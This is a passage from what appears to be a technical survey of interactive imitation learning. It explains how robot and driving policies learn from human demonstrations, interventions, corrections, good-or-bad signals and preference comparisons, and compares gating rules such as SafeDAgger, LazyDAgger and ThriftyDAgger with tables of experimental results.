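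The simulation had 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope. Cloning still did poorly even when the demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. With 200 demonstration steps, WARM-STAGGER still had to learn the edge, while with 3,200 it improved as soon as the interactive labels began.

The benefit was smaller on the simulated robots, where Li and Zhang made demonstrations an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels. When both kinds of label cost the same, the mixture did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, a mixture with the right share of demonstrations did better on the four tasks, but they found that share by trying all three.

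### When the learner can't copy the expert exactly

The argument for cloning requires p, the chance of any mistake in a run, to become small. With continuous actions it never does, because the learner almost never matches the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that p stays large even when n examples are enough to reduce the average error to 1/n. Rounding the actions to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

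In a worst-case example for stable systems, the error in a run of H steps exceeds the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, up to a cap. 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, and the policy that stabilizes one makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. If the system can also be unstable without control, like a pole balanced on end, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

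This doesn't happen on every task with continuous actions. On Walker2d, for example, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in the shortfall up to 500 steps. Li and Zhang's tests also used simulated robots with continuous actions, but the proof behind the R/μ condition covers only discrete actions, so R/μ is a rough guide at best for a real robot arm.

A learner may also be unable to represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at a junction that the car's sensors can't recognise. A humanoid robot can't copy a person's movements exactly because its body is different, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear. More demonstrations don't remove this error. Foster and colleagues show that if an error of ε per step remains, cloning can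 lose up to RHε, so the growth with H² returns. Under the original DAgger bound, the loss is at most μH times the error that remains on the learner's own states.

Since such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, it has to act to find out which ones are serious. Asking the expert doesn't always help with this. A person can push a peg into a tight hole by feel, but a robot without a sense of touch may fail with the same movements and do better with a clumsier method that the expert never uses. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore let the learner practise without asking the expert anything more. Their method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations and improves the policy by trial and error. It starts some of the practice from states in other recordings, such as those of less skilled robots, because the learner is more likely to be able to reach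 those states. This saves expert time but needs many more runs of the learner.

### Reaching the mistakes without a live expert

Another option is noise injection, in which software adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before the machine carries it out. The machine goes slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. This serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images, but the real system produces the off-centre views, so nobody has to work out the geometry.

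*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains why random disturbances can be enough. Noise and the learner's errors both reach the machine through the actions it is given. Noise therefore pushes the machine furthest in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest, and the recordings cover those directions best. If the system is smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, the error in a run grows at most in proportion to the run's length.

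The recording has to keep the expert's intended action, because training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic in the tests. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, since disturbed runs drift away from the normal course.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a single batch of demonstrations recorded with random noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, the simple noise was more reliable than either. Li and Zhang compared STAGGER only with undisturbed demonstrations, so part of its advantage might be available without asking the expert anything during training. The experts in the noise tests were networks, though, so the results don't show how well people can demonstrate a task while noise disturbs their controls. The paper reporting those tests also warns that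 random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots.

Action chunking, or carrying out several actions before observing again, needs no new data and gives the policy fewer chances to react badly to its own small errors. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer sequences greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but observing again after every action did not have the same effect. Chunking works if disturbances die away by themselves, as they do when a low-level controller keeps a robot arm close to its commanded position. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking made performance much worse.

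*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* still uses an expert during training but gets more training data from each intervention. After a round of interventions, software compares the actions the policy would have chosen with the recorded ones to estimate how far the policy tends to stray. It then creates extra starting points at about that distance from the recorded path and computes a smooth path back from each. This takes little computation because the policy's actions are joint positions.

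The paper tests the method on a simulated two-dimensional arm with three joints, which has to reach a target among obstacles. The method starts from 500 demonstrations. The figures are success rates.

| Method | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions only (HG-DAgger) | 79.9% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| With calibrated noise | 82.0% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

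Two rounds with the extra data did slightly better than four without it, so the extra data would save about half of the expert's interventions at that level of success. Cloning alone reached 68.0%, but it used only the original demonstrations, so this doesn't show how well it would have done if the expert had spent the same effort on more demonstrations. A fixed noise level did equally well when the researchers picked the best one afterwards. The best level fell as the policy improved, and in later rounds the largest levels did worse than no noise.

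In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, interventions alone did not improve on cloning's 58.0% success rate. Most collisions happened within the first second, which left little time for an intervention. Calibrated noise raised success to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of more than four percentage points. In both environments, a planning program replaced the human expert and took over when it found that the policy's next actions would cause a collision.

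## What forms can the feedback take, and what does the learner do with each?

Celemin and colleagues order the forms of feedback by how much information each signal carries. Full action labels and interventions come at the top, followed by relative corrections such as "more to the left", good-or-bad signals and preference comparisons. The more informative the feedback, the fewer people can give it. For example, only a skilled driver can name the right steering angle. Almost anyone can say "that was bad", but the learner then has to find out what would have been better.

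### Full action labels

If a is the action that the person names for a visited state s, the learner minimises

Σ ℓ(π(s), a)

over all the labelled pairs in the dataset, where ℓ measures how far the policy's choice is from the person's. It can be the squared difference for a steering angle, or the logarithmic loss for a button press.

The sum is smallest when the learner does exactly what the person would do. Training therefore does not push the learner to outperform its teacher, so the teacher has to be good at the task. However, mistakes in the feedback are fairly easy to repair, because a wrong label has a predictable effect on what the learner does and the teacher can outweigh it with correct ones. Celemin and colleagues also cite several comparisons in which people preferred explaining or showing how to do a task to grading someone else's attempt.

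### Interventions and the steps around them

An intervention doesn't label the learner's own steps, even though the person was watching them. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) get information from those steps by assuming that the person leaves the learner alone while its behaviour is good enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and hands back control once it is good enough again.

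The learner gives every action in state s a cost score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the lowest score. B is a fixed threshold between good enough and bad scores, and a is the action that the learner or the person took.

| Steps | Meaning | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in control, no takeover soon after | Good enough | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Last steps before a takeover | Bad | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
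| Person in control | Copy the person | Sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the other actions a′ |

The learner minimises the sum of all three, with an adjustable weight on the third. HG-DAgger trains only on the steps in the last row. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample in which a learner trained this way can copy every recovery perfectly and still need constant rescuing, because nothing in its training teaches it to avoid the situations it has to be rescued from.

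They also trained a model car to take a sharp right turn, treating the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger needed fewer expert steps to stop colliding, 223 compared with 311. But most of its training data was abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved and steered about 60% more jerkily than the car trained on all three losses, which came close to the human driver's smoothness. Both methods depend on a consistent expert. In a racing game where the simulated expert scored similar-looking situations very differently, both stopped improving early.

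### Which steps should go into the dataset?

Most robot policies learn by imitation and don't have a cost score like this. A developer can still decide how much each step counts by minimising

Σ w ℓ(π(s), a)

with a weight w for every step. HG-DAgger sets w to 1 for the person's steps and 0 for the learner's. Cloning everything sets it to 1 for both. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps both kinds but gives the person's steps more weight, since there are usually far fewer of them. Sirius also favours the person's steps, and it plays down the learner's steps just before a takeover. With CEILing, the person marks which uncorrected stretches are worth copying.

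Keeping the learner's steps is meant to reinforce what it already does well and cover more situations. Celemin and colleagues report that IWR beat HG-DAgger on two simulated tasks, but newer tests are less favourable.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these choices on two simulated household tasks. A person decided when to take over, and a planning program carried out the correction. Each method collected 25 episodes with corrections, retrained, and repeated this four times. For comparison, each method also trained on a single batch of 100 episodes. The figures are success rates in per cent.

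| Task and training data | 25 episodes | 50 | 75 | 100 | One batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge: person's steps only | 51.6 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Fridge: all steps | 70.8 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| Fridge: Sirius weights | 54.8 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Strawberries: person's steps only | 75.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Strawberries: all steps | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
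| Strawberries: Sirius weights | 70.8 | 78.8 | 37.6 | 78.8 | 76.0 |

Before any corrections, the policies succeeded 39.6% of the time at opening a fridge and picking up a radio, and 53.2% of the time at moving strawberries. A fourth method, which froze the original policy and trained a small network to adjust its actions, never reached 50% on either task.

Training on only the person's steps gave the best final results on both tasks. On the fridge task, though, it beat cloning everything by only two points, and cloning everything was ahead for the first three rounds. On the strawberry task, cloning everything ruined a policy that had worked half the time. Ai and colleagues think the policy learned from its own poor actions. The fridge policy was a large pretrained model and the strawberry policy was a smaller one trained only on that task, so the difference in results between the tasks could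 come from the models.

The last column shows that the benefit of retraining more often depends on the choice of data. Using only the person's steps, four rounds beat one batch by 10 points on the fridge task and 3.6 on the strawberry task. With Sirius weights, four rounds did slightly worse than one batch on the fridge task. The 10-point gain is uncertain because the single-batch result had a standard deviation of almost 15 points across evaluation runs.

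Ai and colleagues then used only the person's steps on all eight of their tasks, six of them on physical robots. Average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9% after 100 episodes with corrections, compared with 58.3% after 100 extra demonstrations. The episodes with corrections also supplied fewer human actions than the demonstrations, since only the steps under human control counted. The time under human control per episode fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds. But someone still had to watch every episode, and the team didn't measure the total time this took. The share of steps under human control also depended on the operator, ranging from 12% to 20% over three rounds when three people each trained a robot to hang up a mug.

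### Relabelling the learner's own steps

Copying the learner's old actions can preserve its old mistakes, but dropping those steps wastes most of the recording. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, keep the old observations and replace the actions. Their method, SeRA, works as follows:

1. Take a situation in which the robot acted without a human label, and ask every later version of the policy what it would do there.
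2. Accept the newest version's answer, ã, only if at least ten later versions exist and their answers nearly agree.
3. Train the policy to prefer any action a with ‖a − ã‖ ≤ r‖ã − a_old‖, where a_old is what the robot originally did.

The third step allows for error in the new label. With r = 1, the acceptable actions fill a ball around ã that extends to the old action. For a human correction, r is 0.1 or less, so the policy has to match the correction much more closely.

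The policy predicts 16 actions at a time, so a sequence in which a takeover begins or ends has human labels for only some of its actions. SeRA also trains on the labelled part of these sequences, which the basic method discards. The success rates below, in per cent, come from simulations in which each method collected its own data.

| Training data | Pushing a T-shaped block | Square | Three-piece assembly |
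|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with human labels throughout | 57.9 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
| The same, plus labelled parts of mixed sequences | 71.0 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| The same, plus the robot's own actions (IWR) | 41.2 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
| Labelled parts and new labels (SeRA) | 79.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

On the block task, more of the improvement came from recovering human labels than from relabelling. Adding the robot's own actions hurt performance on all three tasks. Adding only the actions from successful runs usually hurt too, probably because a run can succeed despite some poor actions.

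Relabelling works much worse without the safeguards. When all methods trained on the same fixed dataset, success on the assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5% without the agreement check, and to 36.3% when the learner treated the new labels as nearly exact. Labels that pass the check can still be wrong, because successive versions of a policy can share the same mistake.

On a physical robot picking tomatoes, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the basic method and 12 when that method also used the labelled parts of mixed sequences. All three used the same human feedback. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be chance. The simulated teacher always acted optimally, so the main results don't show how well relabelling works when corrections are poor.

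### Treating a takeover as a penalty

All the imitation methods above copy the person's recovery, which is a problem if the recovery is poor. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real mistake, but a car shouldn't learn to drive up to obstacles and brake hard. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, argue that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They give the step just before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

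E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy avoids the situations that lead to takeovers, whatever the person does after taking control.

This works only if the timing of takeovers carries information. Luo and colleagues assume that the person takes over with high probability, such as 95%, when

Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, learner's action) + δ

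and with low probability otherwise. Here Q is the value that the person places on an action, with higher being better, and δ is how large a difference they tolerate. The person's judgement, Q, can be much better than their skill at the controls.

They tested this with simulated experts of different quality. The results below are for Walker2d, the simulated walking figure, scaled so that a near-optimal policy scores 100.

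| Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

The learner far surpassed the worst expert, but only when the takeovers were well timed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, timing didn't fully explain the improvement, because the learner still scored 75 with random takeovers by an expert who scored about 15.

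The simulated experts used a separate value function to decide when to step in, and Luo and colleagues found that the learner did worse as that function became less accurate. The results therefore apply to teachers who judge better than they act. The same condition appears in Luo and colleagues' theory, where the bound on the learner's shortfall depends on the better of two policies, the one the teacher judges by and the one the teacher acts by. The equivalent bound for DAgger depends only on the policy the teacher acts by.

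Using the method, a robot arm supervised by a real person learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching 100% success in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success in seven rounds. The method uses reinforcement learning, which requires the robot to keep trying things out, so it suits tasks where the person can always stop a bad attempt safely.

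### Relative corrections

A singing teacher who has lost their voice can still tell a pupil to sing a little louder. In the same way, a person can push a policy in the right direction without knowing exactly where it should end up. They watch the learner take an action a and signal h = +1 for more or h = −1 for less. The learner then minimises

(π(s) − (a + he))²

where e is the size of the step. If the car is steering 2° to the left, e is 1° and the person signals "more to the left", the new target is 3°. If that is still too little, the person signals again.

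The best-known method of this kind is COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH). A different method, which learns from good-or-bad signals, has the same acronym, so this one is called "corrective COACH" here. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes how corrective COACH trains a second model to predict the person's feedback in each state and uses it to adjust the step size. The learner takes larger steps where the person keeps pushing the same way and smaller ones where the signals alternate. Both the learner and the second model update every time the person gives feedback.

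In an older method, Advice-Operator Policy Improvement, the teacher waits until the run is over, then selects part of the recording and applies a change to it, such as multiplying the speed by 1.1. Celemin and colleagues consider live correction faster because the teacher sees the effect at once and can correct again.

The teacher needs to know how changing an action affects the task, but doesn't need to be able to do the task. In experiments with corrective COACH, some learners performed better than their teachers, some of whom couldn't do the task at all. If the effect of an action is hard to picture, the teacher can correct the robot's movement instead, and software works out which action would produce the corrected movement. A small user study suggested that this takes less effort.

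Relative corrections only work for actions on a continuous scale, since a choice between unrelated buttons has no "more" or "less". Stored corrections can become misleading, because the target set by an early correction may be only halfway to the right action. Some methods avoid this by updating the policy immediately and then discarding the feedback, which also makes an occasional wrong signal easier to undo.

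### Good-or-bad signals

With a good-or-bad signal, the person grades an action without suggesting another. They need to recognise good behaviour at each moment but don't need to know the right action, so the learner can surpass them. However, the signal carries less information than a suggested action would. Celemin and colleagues note that undoing one mistaken punishment can take many further signals, because the punishment doesn't show the learner what to do instead.

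In TAMER, by Knox and Stone, the learner fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to predict the person's feedback and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the person has already considered the long-term consequences.

Feedback delay makes this harder, because by the time someone presses a button the learner has moved on. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, minimise

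w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the feedback and w is the estimated probability that it refers to that action. They assumed delays of roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds, all equally likely. They tested the method on an Atari bowling game, with nine people each training an agent for 15 minutes. The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the actions that mattered. A different assumption, which gave more weight to short delays, did worse.

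Trainers gave about one feedback signal for every 25 steps, a query rate of 4%. The learner updated after each signal, and again every ten steps using stored feedback. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. This is a good demonstration that people can teach what they can't do, but it covers only one game.

### When a judgement depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that people grade the same action the same way throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two runs, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third run, the dog took the safe but slow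 route for every group.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the third run (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Safe but slow route | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

All three groups graded the same step. People praised it when it was an improvement on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. The task was small and artificial, but tiredness does not easily explain the change from positive to negative feedback. Tiredness could, however, explain why people give less feedback later in training.

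MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as an estimate of the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the score the learner can expect by following its current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the score it can expect by taking action a first. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does. As the learner adopts a good action, the advantage shrinks towards zero, just as people stop praising behaviour they have come to expect.

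Their method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + αf ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and α for the step size. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely, so positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback less likely. To allow for reaction time, the method applies feedback to actions from a fraction of a second earlier, and it spreads some of the credit over older actions.

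A test on a wheeled robot shows how the two interpretations differ. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large value, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Under TAMER, it then started moving. For example, if the learner had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a new reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 3. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

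The same robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each with COACH, but only three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that COACH was designed to support. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges under all three.

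Feedback that depends on the current policy becomes outdated when the policy changes. People praised the dog for taking the slow route because that was better than crossing the green squares, as it had been doing. The same praise is misleading once the dog knows the best route. An action label such as "steer left here" remains good advice however well the learner now drives. Adding every round's feedback to one dataset, as DAgger does, is therefore much safer with action labels than with good-or-bad signals. A long retraining interval causes a similar problem, because people may start to expect the current behaviour before the policy has learned from their earlier praise.

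Throwing away old feedback is expensive, however, when people give so little of it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, store it and multiply each old action's contribution to an update by

π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)

If the policy took an action with probability 0.6 when the person graded it and would now take it with probability 0.3, the feedback on that action counts half as much. This weighting corrects for how often the learner now takes the action, but not for a change in the person's opinion of it, so old praise for a slow route would still count as praise. With this weighting, a learner picked up tasks in the game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

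### Preference comparisons

Here the person only has to pick the better of two trajectories, A and B. Let R(A) be the total reward that the reward model predicts for A. The model usually treats the probability that the person prefers A as

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

and training minimises −log P for the choices people actually made. If R(A) is one point higher than R(B), the model expects people to choose A about 73% of the time. The policy then practises to get a high predicted reward.

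Comparing two attempts demands less skill than any other form of feedback, since anyone who understands the aim of the task can do it. It also doesn't limit the learner to the teacher's own ability. But a single choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't identify which action made one attempt better. A comparison between two recordings doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour, so it shouldn't become outdated the way praise does. It can still become less useful, because the better of two poor attempts may give the reward model little information about good ones.

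The preference method of Christiano and colleagues takes little human effort, but the learner needs a lot of practice. Warnell and colleagues estimate that it needed around 10 million steps in a simulator, compared with a few thousand for their own bowling agents. Those figures come from different tasks, but a physical robot could not easily practise for 10 million steps.

### Matching the form to the situation

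The table applies when the person understands the aim of the task. "Surpass" means that the training method allows the learner to do better than its teacher, not that it usually will.

| Situation | Suitable feedback | Can the learner surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert or planning program can name the right action in any state | Full action labels | Not by design |
| A skilled operator can watch live and recover well | Interventions, starting with the operator's steps only | Not by design |
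| The operator notices trouble in time but recovers poorly, and the robot can practise safely | Interventions, with each takeover as a penalty | Yes |
| Actions are on a continuous scale, and the person knows which way to change them | Relative corrections | Yes |
| The person can't do the task but can judge actions as they happen | Good-or-bad signals, used soon after the person gives them | Yes |
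| People can judge only longer stretches of behaviour, and practice is cheap | Preference comparisons | Yes |

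## Who should decide when the human steps in?

An expert can label every step or only some. If only some steps are labelled, either the expert or the learning system has to choose them. That choice determines the query rate, measured in steps, and which of the learner's mistakes reach the dataset.

If a person labels every step, nobody has to decide when they should step in. But Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that constant labelling quickly exhausts a human driver. Many of the labels also add little. In their racing simulator, a policy trained only by cloning already steered within their chosen tolerance on 78% of its training examples.

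### The person decides

In HG-DAgger, the person takes over whenever the car looks unsafe. No formula defines "unsafe", so the person can use everything they notice, including things the car's sensors miss.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to learn a safety threshold. Their learner was an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all do the same task. The networks tend to agree in situations that the training data cover well and to disagree elsewhere. The learner's doubt measures this disagreement:

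doubt(s) = ‖diag(C(s))‖

C(s) is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs in state s. Its diagonal holds the variances of the steering and speed commands, and the bars denote the length of the vector formed by these variances. Software recorded the doubt each time the person took over. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of these records, because the policy was by then close to its finished form. With 40 takeovers, τ would be the average doubt at the last ten.

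Kelly and colleagues did not use the threshold, τ, to decide who drove during training. They tested it afterwards by starting simulated runs close to other cars. When the doubt at the start was below τ, the policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. When it was above τ, the policy had 7.5 and 12.1. So the moments when people chose to step in gave usable information about danger.

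The driving task was to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues ran it in simulation and then on a physical car with simulated obstacles. The table gives the results for the physical car. The last column measures how far the policy's steering pattern was from a human driver's, so lower is better.

| Training | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
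|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The car drove only about a kilometre with each method, which Kelly and colleagues warn is too little for firm conclusions. The difference between one collision and none is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference between the methods. The simulation provides better evidence. In it, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that drivers gave worse labels as the learner took more control. Their version of DAgger switched control at random throughout, and the expert still made about 44% of the moves in the last round, so the result is stronger evidence against random switching than against labelling every step.

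The number of labels doesn't include the time a person spends constantly watching the learner. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) count every step that the expert has to monitor. With HG-DAgger, 2,000 monitored steps produced 900 labels in their driving simulator and about 200 in a simple grid world. The expert also has to watch attentively, since Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

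### The first machine gates

SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, was an early attempt to let the learning system decide when it needs help. Let gap(s) be the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's:

gap(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²

The expert should drive when gap(s) > τ, but computing the gap requires the expert's action, which the method is trying to avoid requesting. SafeDAgger therefore trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether the gap exceeds τ. The expert drives and gives labels only where the safety policy predicts that it does. SafeDAgger retrains both networks after each round. Zhang and Cho argue that this prediction can be easier than driving, since it may be enough to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

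The SafeDAgger experiments used a steering scale from −1 to 1 and τ = 0.0025, which allows a steering difference of up to 0.05. After three rounds, the policy drove the test tracks perfectly without help. DAgger added the same number of labels, drawn at random from a much larger collection, and learned more slowly. This is good evidence that the choice of which states to label matters.

The expert, however, was a program that could take over instantly. A person needs time to respond, which adds to the feedback delay, and a fast-moving car can't stop and wait. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but one second gives someone who was doing something else little time to take over.

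Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that a single τ is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall. Agreement can also be a coincidence. When they trained a learner to balance a pendulum, its actions matched the expert's by chance in some unfamiliar and dangerous states, so a rule based only on the gap left it in control there. Their rule lets the learner act only if

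gap(s) ≤ τ and Var(s) ≤ χ

where Var(s) is the variance of the ensemble's actions and χ is a second threshold. The reasoning is that experts stay away from danger, so a state unlike anything in the expert's data is more likely to be dangerous. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, variance alone worked better than the gap alone. For the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert during training, it produced a better learner.

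EnsembleDAgger was designed for safety and doesn't save labels. It compares the learner's action with the expert's actual action, so the expert has to label every step (a query rate of 100%). Later researchers used its variance condition alone as a rule for requesting help.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A gate with one threshold tends to return control too early. The gap falls just below τ, the learner takes over, the gap rises again, and the person has to come back. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, uses a high threshold for taking control and a low one for returning it:

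- The person takes over when the predicted gap is at least β_H.
- The learner takes over again after the measured gap falls below β_R, where β_R < β_H.

While the person is in control, their actions are known, so software can measure the gap and no longer has to predict it.

The invented trace below shows the gap, in degrees of steering, at each of ten steps. The single threshold is 5, and the pair of thresholds is β_H = 5 and β_R = 2. For simplicity, the predictions are always right and the gaps are the same whoever drives.

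| Step | Gap | In control, one threshold | In control, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Learner | Learner |
| 2 | 6 | Person | Person |
| 3 | 4 | Learner | Person |
| 4 | 7 | Person | Person |
| 5 | 4 | Learner | Person |
| 6 | 6 | Person | Person |
| 7 | 3 | Learner | Person |
| 8 | 1 | Learner | Person |
| 9 | 2 | Learner | Learner |
| 10 | 3 | Learner | Learner |

With one threshold, control switches six times and the person acts for three steps. With two, it switches twice and the person acts for seven steps. If one switch takes as long as L actions, the burden is 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 7 with two, so the second threshold reduces the burden whenever a switch takes longer than a single action. At L = 30, the burdens are 183 and 67.

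With a trained network as the expert, LazyDAgger reduced switching by 79% on HalfCheetah, 56% on Walker2D and 46% on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, compared with SafeDAgger. On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger's total burden was lower however long a switch took. On the other two robots its takeovers were longer, so its total burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions on Walker2D and 7.6 on Ant. Some of the extra actions were useful, since SafeDAgger's shorter takeovers trained a worse policy on Ant.

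Hoque and colleagues also had a physical robot smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, with a person helping when the robot asked. The policy had finished learning, so the experiment tested the gate as a way to get help during use.

| Gate | Successes in 10 trials | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

The robot mostly failed under SafeDAgger, but mostly succeeded with nine more human actions and 32 fewer switches of control. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the person had moved the cloth past the difficult part.

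### A fixed budget for requests

All these thresholds need tuning, and a badly chosen one can flood the person with requests or produce none. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the user choose a budget α instead, the share of steps at which the robot may request help. The robot makes a request when

Novelty(s) > δ_H or Risk(s) > β_H

Novelty is the ensemble variance. Risk covers states that are familiar but unforgiving, such as the moment when a robot has to lower a ring over a peg. It is

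Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

where Q estimates the chance that the learner will complete the task from there, with later success counting for less. The learner gets control back when gap(s) < δ_R and Risk(s) < β_R.

Software sets the thresholds from the states the learner has already visited. With α = 1%, it sets δ_H so that 1% of those states exceed it in novelty, and β_H so that 1% exceed it in risk. β_R is the median risk, and δ_R is the average gap over the states the person visited.

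In a simulated version of the ring task, a person made corrections with a keyboard. The figures for human involvement below are averages per successful training episode. The last column gives the finished policy's successes when it worked alone.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 |
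| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced a better policy than HG-DAgger, in which the person chooses when to step in. But its budget limits only how often takeovers begin, not how long they last. The person made 42% of all actions in these episodes, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger, so the better policy also had more than twice as many labels per episode. The extra labels don't explain all of the improvement, since a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty rule used 35.1 human actions and succeeded only 49 times. A version without the risk rule also succeeded 49 times.

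On a physical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar numbers of human actions. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

### Gates that adapt to the learner

If the human steps in for the most novel 1% of states, the intervention rate stays at 1% however good the learner becomes. A fixed variance threshold has a similar problem, because the ensemble's predictions can still differ in places where the learner now drives well.

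The adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) of Cai and colleagues learns when a person would step in. It starts with one or two human-gated runs and then trains a function Q(s, a) on the states where the expert acted. This Q is a score for needing help, unlike the one in ThriftyDAgger:

- The expert's own action gets a target of −1.
- The learner's action gets a target of +1 if its gap from the expert's is larger than ε, the average gap in the expert's data.

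The learner requests help when the score of its chosen action, Q(s, π(s)), exceeds a threshold β, and takes control back when the gap between its action and the expert's is at most ε. Software keeps resetting β so that 5% of the learner's scores exceed it. Actions that differ from the expert's count as +1, so the scores fall as the learner comes to match the expert. Training also spreads high scores back to the steps before a mistake, so that the learner can request help before making it. Removing this part of the training cut success in a driving simulator from 82% to 57%.

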